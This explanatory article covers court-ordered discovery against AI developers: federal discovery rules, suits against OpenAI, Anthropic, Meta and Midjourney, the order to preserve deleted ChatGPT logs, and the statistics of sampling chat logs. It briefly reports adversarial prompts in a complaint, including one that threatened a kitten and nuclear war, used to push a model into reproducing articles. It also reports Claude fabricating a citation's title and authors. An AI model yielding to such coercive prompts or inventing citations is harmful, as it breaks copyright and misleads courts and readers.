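# Court-ordered discovery of AI model weights, training data and chat logs

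## What discovery is and what an AI company holds that a court can reach

Discovery is the stage of a United States lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Rules 26 to 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern it in federal courts. *Discovery Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a handbook chapter, describes the purposes of discovery as finding facts and reducing surprises at trial. The lawyers do most of the work among themselves, and a judge steps in when one side refuses a request or the other asks for too much.

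Since 2023, copyright owners have used this procedure against the developers of AI models. *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 128 such suits in the United States on July 19, 2026. The plaintiffs have demanded material that the companies otherwise keep private, including training datasets, stored user conversations and staff messages.

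### From complaint to trial

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what the defendant did and which law it broke. The defendant answers the complaint or asks the judge to dismiss some or all of the claims. The lawyers must then confer to plan discovery, and neither side may ordinarily demand evidence from anyone before they do. Rule 26(f), reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery*, requires them to discuss how to preserve evidence and in what form to exchange electronic records. They then have 14 days to send the court a written plan.

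Next, each side discloses, without waiting for a request, the witnesses and documents it may use to support its case. The parties then request further documents, take depositions (sworn questioning outside the courtroom) and exchange expert witnesses' reports. Towards the end, either side may move for summary judgment, which means asking the judge to decide a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no factual dispute that matters. Any remaining claims go to trial.

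Before discovery begins, a party must stop deleting possible evidence once a lawsuit is under way or foreseeable. In 2025 this preservation duty led a court to order OpenAI to keep its ChatGPT logs.

### The rules that decide what changes hands

Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party can demand only evidence that is "relevant to any party's claim or defense", that no privilege protects, and that justifies the burden of producing it (proportionality). Privilege mainly protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer. To decide proportionality, the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the evidence would help resolve the case, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit. When the defendant is a rich company with enormous records, its resources favor allowing discovery,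 but the burden of producing the records weighs against it. The litigators Scobie and Edwards (2026) point out in *Litigation 2026* that relevance is broader in discovery than at trial, so a party can obtain a document that no jury would be allowed to see.

Rule 34 covers documents, electronic data and physical things. The requesting side must describe each category "with reasonable particularity", and the responding side has 30 days to agree or object. An objection must state whether the responding side is holding anything back because of it. The responding side may hand over a copy (production) or let the requesting side examine evidence that stays under the responding side's control (inspection). The rule also covers testing and sampling, which matters when a dataset is too large for anyone to read.

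A company that wants to protect its secrets can seek a protective order under Rule 26(c), limiting who may see discovered material and what they may do with it. It must first try to resolve the dispute with its opponent, and it must show good cause for the order. The judge can forbid the discovery outright or order that a trade secret "be revealed only in a specified way".

Often no single employee knows how a company assembled a dataset over several years. Rule 30(b)(6) addresses this with the corporate-representative deposition. The opponent lists the topics and the company chooses the witnesses, who must testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out, even if they have no personal knowledge of it. By default the deposition is limited to one day of seven hours, and the opponent may use the testimony against the company for any purpose.

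Outsiders such as a cloud host, a data supplier or a former employee may also hold evidence. A lawyer can obtain it with a subpoena under Rule 45 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Rule 45. Subpoena*). The judge must quash or modify a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and may do the same for one that would expose a trade secret. The judge can instead order disclosure of the trade secret on conditions if the requesting side shows a substantial need and ensures that the outsider receives reasonable compensation.

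Courts enforce discovery under Rule 37. A party whose request is refused can move to compel, and the loser of that motion usually pays the winner's expenses. If a party disobeys the resulting order, the judge may treat disputed facts as established, exclude its evidence, enter judgment against it or hold it in contempt. When electronic records are lost, a separate part of the rule allows the harshest sanctions only against a party that meant to deprive its opponent of the records.

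District judges commonly pass discovery disputes to a magistrate judge. Under Rule 72(a), as Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* reproduces it, a party has 14 days to object to the magistrate judge's order, and the district judge changes only what is "clearly erroneous or is contrary to law". This standard is hard to meet, so the first ruling on a discovery dispute carries great weight in practice. OpenAI objected to the order to preserve its chat logs, and the district judge left it in place in June 2025, according to *In Re*, the legal news service Law360's page on the case.

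### Five suits and where they stand

The OpenAI copyright litigation combines suits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) traces it to complaints by the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, in September 2023 and by The New York Times that December. In April 2025 about a dozen such cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, with Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handling discovery disputes. The news plaintiffs are The New York Times, the Daily News group, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. Both groups of plaintiffs and both defendants moved for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. The Guild, itself a plaintiff, reported in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that by November 24 the briefing in the authors' case was complete but the court had not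 yet scheduled a hearing.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over the training of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on lyrics to songs by artists such as Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose to find that Anthropic had infringed 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic filed its own motion in April. Judge Lee heard argument on October 21 and 30, and fair use was then left for her to decide. Separate claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, over more than 20,000 songs, failed in early November, but the publishers may amend them and try again, according to Law360's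 *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

According to the court's opinion in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Anthropic amassed a central library meant to hold "all the books in the world" and drew on it to train its models. In June 2025 the court held that the training was fair use but that building the library from pirated books was not. Anthropic then settled with a class of authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book by the estimate in Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*.

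Days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vincent Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* on fair use in training. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries, websites offering pirated books and papers, and using the books to train its Llama models. On July 30, 2026, the law professor Contreras (2026) listed the case as awaiting trial on other issues, with no immediate appeal on fair use.

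Discovery is still going on in *Disney v. Midjourney*. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which develops an image generator, in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued in September, and the federal court in Los Angeles consolidated the cases. The studios allege that Midjourney's models produce their characters, including Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a protocol for delivering the company's training data to the studios' lawyers and experts, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney's motion for judgment on the contributory infringement claim was still pending then.

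### What the company holds

| Evidence | What a party could prove with it |
|---|---|
| Training data: the text, images or other material from which a model learned, with any captions and source records | Whether the company copied a particular work, where it got the copy and how often it used it |
| Model weights: the numbers learned in training | Whether the model, under test, gives back passages of a work; anyone with the weights and the code to run them has the model itself |
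| Source code for collecting, filtering, training and answering | How engineers selected and cleaned the data, and what they built to block copied output |
| Chat logs: the stored record of conversations, both prompts and answers | How often the product reproduces a work for real users, and whether they use it in place of the original |
| Internal tests | What the company had measured about copying, and when |
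| Staff messages | What employees knew about the source of the data, and what they expected the product to do to the market |

Copyright plaintiffs press hardest for the training data and the chat logs, because each is good evidence on a question where the other is weak. The training data helps show whether the company copied the work at all. A chatbot's answer is poor proof of that, since a model might produce a paragraph of a news article because the article was in its training data, because another site in the data quoted it, or because the model fetched the page while composing the answer (retrieval). Searching the dataset can settle whether it contains the article.

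Proof of copying does not by itself win the case, because fair use, a defense in section 107 of the Copyright Act, excuses some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Chat logs are relevant to these factors because they can show whether the product reproduces the work for its users or replaces it. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports both kinds of evidence, the publishers' count of articles taken for training and OpenAI's count of verbatim passages in a sample of logs.

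The legal arguments further separate the role of the datasets from that of the logs. In a brief supporting OpenAI, the United States government urges courts to judge each use separately and to distinguish internal training from public outputs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and backs neither side, told the court that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If Judge Stein took either view, plaintiffs could show from the datasets that OpenAI had copied every article and still lose on training. Their remaining case would depend heavily on the logs. In the lyrics suit, Anthropic argues that users, not the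 company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). On that theory, it matters who typed the prompt and why. At the October 30 hearing, Judge Lee complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* is the clearest case of evidence deciding the result. Judge Chhabria thought that AI-generated works might flood a market and crowd out human authors, and that this theory would often win. But he wrote that courts "must decide cases based on the evidence presented by the parties", and the authors suing Meta had presented too little evidence of such harm. In the OpenAI litigation, Microsoft (2026) similarly argues in its own motion that the authors struggled in discovery to substantiate the harms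 they fear.

### How this differs from a regulator's audit

A regulator's power to demand records comes from the statute that created or empowered it. The drafters of Rule 45 noted in 1937 that the rule does not govern the enforcement of subpoenas from bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission. An agency may examine whatever its statute covers, whether or not anyone has sued. Discovery requires a lawsuit, and its scope depends on the parties' claims and defenses. In October 2025, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to keep ChatGPT's outputs out of the authors' case, arguing in part that the additional claim would make discovery more onerous. He let the claim go forward, and the outputs became relevant evidence. By the same logic, a novelist suing over pirated books has no evident ground for asking how a model responds to requests for help with a cyberattack.

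The scope of discovery also depends on what the defendant pleads, and the plaintiff may have to produce its own files. Midjourney, which relies on fair use, sought information about the studios' own use of AI. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some of that material and rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or as covering documents prepared for litigation, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covered only AI use that led to images and video for consumers. According to Syzov (2026), in *Midjourney*, the company tried to lift that limit, arguing that the studios could otherwise choose documents that support their claim of market harm and withhold those that would help Midjourney's defense. The studios' lead lawyer had already called the demand a fishing expedition.

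An auditor reports to the agency or the public, but discovered material goes first to the opponent's lawyers and experts, usually under a protective order. They have a strong motive to search it thoroughly and an equally strong motive to show the judge only what helps their client. The public sees only the unredacted parts of what the parties quote in their filings. In the news publishers' case, PPC Land found traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' internal remarks redacted in the September 2026 briefs. If a case settles, evidence that neither side has filed by then may never become public.

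## The duty to preserve: the order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

Discovery can produce only evidence that still exists, so the preservation duty matters most when a company routinely deletes records. OpenAI deletes chats every day at its users' request. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to stop, and for about four and a half months it kept conversations users had deleted.

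### When the duty begins and what it demands

In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party has notice that the evidence is relevant to litigation, or should know that it may be relevant to a future suit. Under that test, OpenAI's duty towards The New York Times began no later than December 27, 2023, the day the newspaper sued.

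In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a trader accused her bank of sex discrimination, and the bank had lost backup tapes. The judge held that a party expecting a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion and impose a "litigation hold" on relevant documents. But she said a company need not keep every email or electronic document, because such a rule would cripple large corporations. In the ChatGPT dispute, OpenAI (2025) relied on this limit in a brief of May 23, and Wang quoted the litigation hold requirement in a June 2025 *Order*.

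Ordinarily a company decides for itself what the duty to preserve covers, and it risks sanctions if it decides wrongly. A judge can instead decide for the company by issuing a preservation order. OpenAI argued that judges should issue one only if they have some "substantial basis" for believing it would serve a useful purpose, a standard it took from a 2010 decision involving the oil company Chevron.

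A preserved chat stays with OpenAI, and the other side can obtain it only through a separate request, to which OpenAI may object. At a hearing on May 27, 2025, Judge Wang said she was "absolutely not" interested in making OpenAI produce the newly preserved data to the plaintiffs, according to the transcript quoted in OpenAI's *[Proposed] Order re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025). She explained in June that she wanted to learn whether the deleted chats differed from the retained ones, which would matter if the plaintiffs later sought sanctions for lost evidence. The 20 million conversations that OpenAI later had to hand over came from its ordinary records.

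### From the first refusal to the order of May 13

OpenAI said it described its deletion policy to the Times's lawyers on February 29, 2024, told them that keeping every chat indefinitely was not feasible, and heard no objection until December. The news plaintiffs said they first learned of the policy in November 2024. On January 13, 2025, they asked for an order preserving all chat logs. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025).

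At a January 22 hearing, Judge Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation". OpenAI quoted this ruling in its response to the *News Plaintiffs' Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter* (2025). She told both sides to keep discussing privacy and technology. She also asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats users wanted erased, and what legal reason it had for saying it could not, "as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI's lawyers cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

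The dispute resumed after the cases went to Judge Stein. On April 30 he ordered every party to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, but said in a footnote that he was not resolving any dispute about chat logs. That evening a lawyer for the Times asked OpenAI to stop deleting the logs. OpenAI's lawyer replied before midnight that the company was already taking reasonable steps, and pointed to the footnote.

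On May 7, the plaintiffs' law firm filed Rothwell Figg's *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter Regarding News Plaintiffs' Motion* (2025) with a declaration by Lillian Dai, a consultant who had compared the volume of chats that OpenAI kept and deleted after the suit began. In a letter of May 14, OpenAI (2025) objected that the plaintiffs had focused on an unrepresentative period around New Year 2024. The public copies of both filings omit the figures, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

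The plaintiffs' full letter appeared on the docket on May 12. The next day, in an *Order* (2025), Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further order. Her reasons were that OpenAI still had not said whether it had set the deleted chats aside, or would do so without an order, and that the plaintiffs' letter suggested the volume of deleted chats was significant. OpenAI had not yet answered the letter, in which the plaintiffs accused it of deleting data in response to events in the lawsuit. It later denied the accusation in a sworn declaration.

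### The failed challenges and the agreed end

OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider. She refused on May 16 in a second *Order* (2025) but left the company free to renew its request. By then OpenAI had begun to comply, which answered her January question about whether it could. She wrote that the relevance of the deleted chats and the proportionality of keeping them remained open questions, so OpenAI had to preserve the chats before the court had decided whether the burden was justified. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, describe this approach as preservation first and argument later.

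At the May 27 hearing, Judge Wang said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Two days later she told the parties to start sampling the chats. On June 3, OpenAI (2025) objected to the order before Judge Stein, calling it "sweeping" and "unprecedented".

Judge Stein heard argument on June 26 and denied OpenAI's objection the same day, giving his reasons aloud, according to MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reported that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Because he was reviewing Judge Wang's order under a deferential standard,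 he had to find only that she could reasonably infer this, not that users actually behaved this way. He also noted that OpenAI's user agreement allows it to keep data for legal process, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

The parties eventually ended the order themselves. On October 9, 2025, the court approved the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which released OpenAI from saving newly deleted chats as of September 26. It had three main exceptions and reservations:

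- OpenAI must still keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
- OpenAI must continue to save chats from accounts associated with about 90 web domains that the news plaintiffs listed, wherever the user is. Most of the names suggest news sites, such as worldnewsera.com and breakinglatest.news, but the agreement does not explain why the plaintiffs chose them.
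- Both sides kept their rights and duties under Rule 37(e), the rule on lost electronic records.

The second of these resembles an offer OpenAI made in May, when it proposed that the plaintiffs identify users who had generated relevant answers and that it preserve the chats from those accounts. The plaintiffs rejected the offer at the time.

OpenAI claims in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* to have "restored our users' control over their private chats". That is accurate for chats deleted after September 26. But OpenAI lost every motion against the order, and in October 2025 it told users that it was still storing limited data from April to September. The period starts in April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so the May 13 order also covered chats already awaiting erasure. The news plaintiffs have since accused OpenAI of breaking the order.

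### Which users it covered, and who tried to intervene

As written, Judge Wang's order covered all output logs, but she narrowed it at the May 27 hearing. The table is based on OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a statement to its users. Developers use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Product | OpenAI's usual practice | Effect of the order |
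|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team | Erases deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Covered |
| API, standard terms | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Covered |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats | Exempt |
| API with zero data retention | Never stores the inputs or outputs | Unaffected, because there was nothing to keep |

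The order also covered Temporary Chats, which disappear from the user's view when closed. The news plaintiffs had asked about Enterprise data in their May letter, so exempting it was a real concession to OpenAI's business customers.

Two users tried to join the case to challenge the order. The first, Jason Bramble, filed a *Motion to Intervene by Jason Bramble, President of Spark Innovations Corp* to protect business data that his software consulting company and its subsidiary had generated with ChatGPT. Judge Wang denied the motion on May 29 because a corporation must be represented by a lawyer, and Bramble is not a lawyer.

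Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user without a lawyer, filed a motion on June 6. Hunt claimed a constitutional privacy interest in the chats and a contractual right to have them deleted on schedule, and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Judge Wang replied that courts are not law enforcement agencies, and denied the motion on June 20. She wrote that Hunt had not attached the required pleading and had filed too late, because the parties had been disputing the deletions in court filings since January. She added that users' privacy was a collateral issue in a copyright case, that OpenAI was already contesting the order, and that the disclosure Hunt feared depended on later rulings that might never come.

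Judge Wang's reasoning on lateness is hard on ordinary users. She counted the delay from letters on a court docket that hardly any ChatGPT customer would have read, and at that time she had refused to order wholesale preservation. Her reliance on OpenAI to defend users' interests is more persuasive, at least for the order itself, because the company fought it before both judges.

### The case for keeping deleted chats, and OpenAI's replies

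The news plaintiffs argue first that deleted chats may be relevant. They allege that some of ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyrights, so a stored answer could itself be an infringing copy. Judge Wang observed that nobody disputed the relevance of the logs as a whole. OpenAI replied that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it already kept. Both sides accepted that experts could study only a sample. OpenAI also cited the plaintiffs' estimate that about 0.006 percent of conversations might bear on their claims.

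That percentage is less helpful to OpenAI than it appears. Applied to the more than 60 billion conversation records OpenAI held, it comes to about 3.6 million conversations. But those would all be among the chats OpenAI retained anyway, so the figure shows that the logs matter, but not that the deleted ones do.

Relevance also limits discovery into a plaintiff's own records. OpenAI and Microsoft demanded the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool that the Times used, and alleged that the newspaper had failed to keep about five months of them. In her *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025), Wang denied the requests for the logs and for a deposition about the missing months because the defendants had shown neither relevance nor proportionality.

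The plaintiffs' case depends most heavily on the second premise, that people who use ChatGPT to get around paywalls are more likely to delete their chats. If deleted and retained chats contain copied articles equally often, a sample of retained chats gives an accurate rate of copying, and the deletions do the plaintiffs little harm. If deleted chats contain them more often, the sample understates the copying. Suppose users delete a tenth of all chats, and a deleted chat is five times as likely as a retained one to contain a copied article. The true rate of copying would then be 1.4 times the rate in the retained sample (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5).

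At the January conference, Judge Wang illustrated the premise with a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. OpenAI answered that the plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone had done this. It argued that the examples of copying in their complaints came from contrived prompts, including one that threatened a kitten and nuclear war unless the model completed an article. The Times's lawyer had conceded in 2024 that one such exhibit did not show how an average person uses the product. OpenAI also cited *Griffith v. TikTok* (2024), in which a California court saw no basis for inferring that deleted data differed materially from the sample TikTok had offered.

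OpenAI's objection is strongest for the API. OpenAI deletes API logs on a fixed schedule, and customers cannot ask it to delete particular ones, so users cannot selectively delete evidence of wrongdoing. Judge Wang nevertheless kept API data under the order.

OpenAI proposed a test of this premise in its draft order of June 6. The draft called for two random samples of five million records each from American users of ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro. One would come from all chats over a 30-day period and the other only from those that OpenAI would normally retain. OpenAI would then count prompts containing the plaintiffs' names, their web domains or the word "paywall". If the parties or the court found no material difference between the samples, the preservation order would end.

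The design would have missed some of what the plaintiffs feared because it searched only users' prompts, not the answers. A user who pasted in a headline without naming the newspaper would not have counted. Mixing deleted chats with retained ones would also have diluted any difference between them. At a hit rate of 0.006 percent, the retained sample would produce about 300 hits. Under the earlier assumptions, the mixed sample would produce about 420, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If deleted chats were only twice as likely as retained ones to produce a hit, the mixed sample would produce about 330, and chance could easily explain the difference.

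The third premise is that nobody can recover the data once it is gone. OpenAI agreed that it could not retrieve chats that it had erased for users. A court can therefore correct an order that preserves too much by allowing deletion later, but it cannot correct one that preserves too little. OpenAI replied that the same reasoning would justify preserving almost anything, and compared the order to forbidding every Gmail user to delete emails in case some contained copyrighted articles. This is a reasonable concern, and the limit in *Zubulake* exists to address it. But the Gmail comparison fits this case less well, because the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT itself produces the copies, whereas Gmail only carries what its users write.

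OpenAI also argued that the burden was disproportionate, estimating that saving everything would take months of engineering work, at a cost withheld from its public filings. The news plaintiffs called these concerns "overstated" for a company that already stored tens of billions of chats, according to MediaPost. The estimate was for rebuilding OpenAI's data systems, which Judge Wang never made the company do. OpenAI acknowledged in June that she had limited the order to data it had already preserved.

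The risk to users' privacy is a stronger objection. People tell ChatGPT about illnesses, money and immigration problems, and OpenAI argued that they speak freely because they can delete what they say. Even if the plaintiffs never see a stored chat, it could be exposed by a security breach or a later court order. OpenAI's terms weaken its argument somewhat because they had always allowed it to keep data when the law required it, though few users would have expected that exception to apply to everyone at once.

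### When a privacy law requires deletion

A company can override a user's preference without breaking any law, but the conflict is sharper if a statute requires the company to delete the data. Judge Wang addressed this in one clause of her May 13 order, telling OpenAI to keep the logs even if, in the words of OpenAI's lawyer, "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it to delete them. She did not name any such law or analyze whether one applied, and she did not return to the question on May 16.

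American privacy statutes pose little difficulty. California's, for example, gives consumers a right to deletion but exempts data that a business needs in order to comply with a legal obligation. Foreign law is harder. The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), in which victims of a plane crash in Iowa sought documents from two French manufacturers. A French statute made it a crime to hand over such evidence outside treaty procedures. The Supreme Court held that such a law does not deprive an American court of its power to order a party before it to produce evidence. Judges should still consider the foreign country's interests, by weighing:

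- how important the evidence is to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether the requesting side can get it by other means;
- whether refusal would harm important American interests more than compliance would harm those of the foreign country.

This test would have weighed against disclosing Europeans' deleted chats, because the request covered everything, the chats began abroad, and OpenAI had billions of others to sample. The plaintiffs could answer that the Supreme Court devised the test for disclosure, which intrudes more than preservation. Neither judge's written order discusses these factors. OpenAI did not press them either, and its two main briefs list neither *Aérospatiale* nor any foreign statute among their authorities. In its May 23 brief, OpenAI asserted that preservation "complicates" compliance with privacy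 laws abroad, but did not argue that it made compliance impossible.

The foreign law most directly involved is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for instance when a company no longer needs it or when they withdraw their consent. Article 5 forbids keeping identifiable data longer than its purpose requires. Campbell argues in a law review's online post that the American order conflicted directly with both articles and exposed OpenAI to fines, which can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

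The conflict is less clear-cut than Campbell suggests, because Article 17 has exceptions. One covers data that a company must keep under EU or member state law, so an American judge's order does not qualify. Another covers data necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", and it is not limited to European courts. OpenAI could have invoked that exception, but it would have had to show that keeping the chats was necessary, which would have been awkward because it was telling two American judges that the deleted chats were useless.

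Article 48 concerns a later step, the transfer or disclosure of personal data. A foreign court's judgment requiring a company to do either is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the regulation's other grounds for transfer remain available. The article would cover an order to hand European users' chats to American plaintiffs, but it does not obviously cover an order to keep data where it already is.

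In its statement to users, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR but did not answer it. It wrote that it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the Times's demand did not match its privacy standards. The October agreement then removed the problem for European users by letting OpenAI delete their stored chats, except those from the listed accounts. Coverage depended on where a request originated, so the agreement did not help a German with chats from a trip to New York.

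No European regulator is known to have taken public action over the order. Ireland's Data Protection Commission was the most likely to do so, because OpenAI's European subsidiary is based in Ireland. The commission (2025) had recently handled an unrelated complaint against that subsidiary, which the Dutch regulator had forwarded to it as the competent authority. Its decision is dated May 9, 2025, four days before Judge Wang's order.

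## Relevance and proportionality: how many conversations must be handed over

To see any of the chat logs OpenAI had kept, the news plaintiffs had to show that the logs were relevant and that handing them over was proportional to the needs of the case. Judge Wang ruled for them on 20 million conversations in November 2025, and in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more.

### The two tests applied to chat logs

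Evidence is relevant if it bears on any party's claim or defense. A ChatGPT answer that repeats a Times article supports the newspaper's infringement claim. A conversation about a cover letter doesn't support that claim, but it may help OpenAI's fair use defense, which relies partly on the argument that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the plaintiffs' works. The hardest question about the logs was whether relevance to the defense alone could justify disclosing a conversation.

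Most of the proportionality factors favor the plaintiffs. Only OpenAI has the logs, it can afford to process them, and the sums at stake are large. But much of the burden falls on users who are not parties to the suit and have no chance to object. A judge can reduce that burden by ordering fewer conversations, filtering out irrelevant ones, or removing names and restricting who may read the conversations. The parties agreed to use a sample but disagreed about filtering it.

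### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024, the news plaintiffs asked for chat logs related to their content. In a brief of November 24, 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained that it could not search for them directly because it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the creation date, remain searchable. OpenAI would have had to decompress billions of conversations to find every chat that mentioned The New York Times, so both sides accepted a sample.

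On May 20, 2025, the plaintiffs proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. In July the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million while saying they would keep asking for more, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In August they gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, chosen from metadata that did not show what anyone had written. The conversations were randomly selected from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded those of business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

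Reports differ on what fraction of the stored logs the 20 million represented. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) put it at 0.5 percent but also said that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs. These figures are inconsistent, because 20 million is 0.5 percent of only 4 billion. *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2025) gave less than 0.05 percent, which implies more than 40 billion logs. That fits the figure of more than 60 billion records in the court filings, of which 20 million is about 0.03 percent. The 0.5 percent figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

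OpenAI then spent more than two months retrieving the conversations and removing identifying details. On October 14 the plaintiffs asked it to commit to handing over the whole sample. OpenAI replied that it would help them find the relevant conversations within it, and the next day the plaintiffs asked the court to compel production of everything. They accused OpenAI of reneging on a deal. OpenAI maintained that the 20 million conversations were only a pool to search. Judge Wang later asked why, in that case, the company had de-identified all of them, and OpenAI answered that it always does so before analyzing the content of users' conversations. She did not have to decide whether there had been an agreement, because she held that full production was appropriate either way.

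### What a sample can show

The music publishers suing Anthropic had already fought over sample size. They wanted to know how often people asked Claude for song lyrics, and the court ordered a representative sample from hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic offered 1 million, and the publishers asked for 24.5 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Concord Music v. Anthropic dispute sampling protocol for Claude prompts* (2025). Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, used the standard formula for a very large population:

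n = Z² × (1 − p) ÷ (E² × p)

In the formula, n is the sample size, p is the expected share of records that contain the event, and E is the margin of error as a fraction of p. Z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p at 0.006 percent and a 25 percent margin, the formula gives 1,024,365 records. With a 5 percent margin, it gives about 25.6 million, close to the number the publishers requested.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen settled on a sample of 5 million pairs of prompts and answers, which gives a margin of error of about 11.3 percent. Both experts had accepted margins of 10 to 25 percent as statistically valid. She required half the pairs to be drawn at random from the weeks before the suit and half from the five months after it. She also struck a paragraph of Chen's declaration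 because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format its citations, and Claude had given a real article a fictitious title and authors. The judge wrote that this undermined the declaration's credibility and contributed to her decision.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between 20 million and 120 million ChatGPT conversations. If ChatGPT reproduces a passage of an article in one conversation per million, a sample of 20 million should contain about 20 cases, and a sample of 120 million about 120. The actual counts will vary by chance, and the variation will be proportionally larger in the smaller sample.

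A sample might also contain no cases. If the true rate is r, the probability of finding none in n conversations is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So at 95 percent confidence, the highest rate consistent with finding none is about 3 divided by the sample size. The last column applies that rate to a store of 60 billion conversations.

| Sample | Expected cases at one per million | Likely range (95%) | Highest rate if no cases appear | Cases that could still exist in the store |
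|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 20 | 11 to 29 | 1 in 6.7 million | 9,000 |
| 120 million | 120 | 99 to 141 | 1 in 40 million | 1,500 |
| 1.4 billion | 1,400 | 1,327 to 1,473 | 1 in 467 million | about 130 |

A sample's precision depends on the number of conversations in it and hardly at all on the fraction of the store it covers, so the confusion between 0.5 and 0.05 percent makes no practical difference. A sample of 20 million may be enough to estimate an overall rate, since it would contain 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations at the prevalence the plaintiffs estimated, 0.001 to 0.006 percent. A larger sample matters more for narrower questions. For example, 20 cases of copying spread evenly over the five groups of news plaintiffs would leave four each, too few to show whether copying became rarer from one year to the next.

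These calculations assume that the sample represents the whole store and that the experts recognize every copied passage. The sample does not include chats that OpenAI had already erased.

### The orders of November and December 2025

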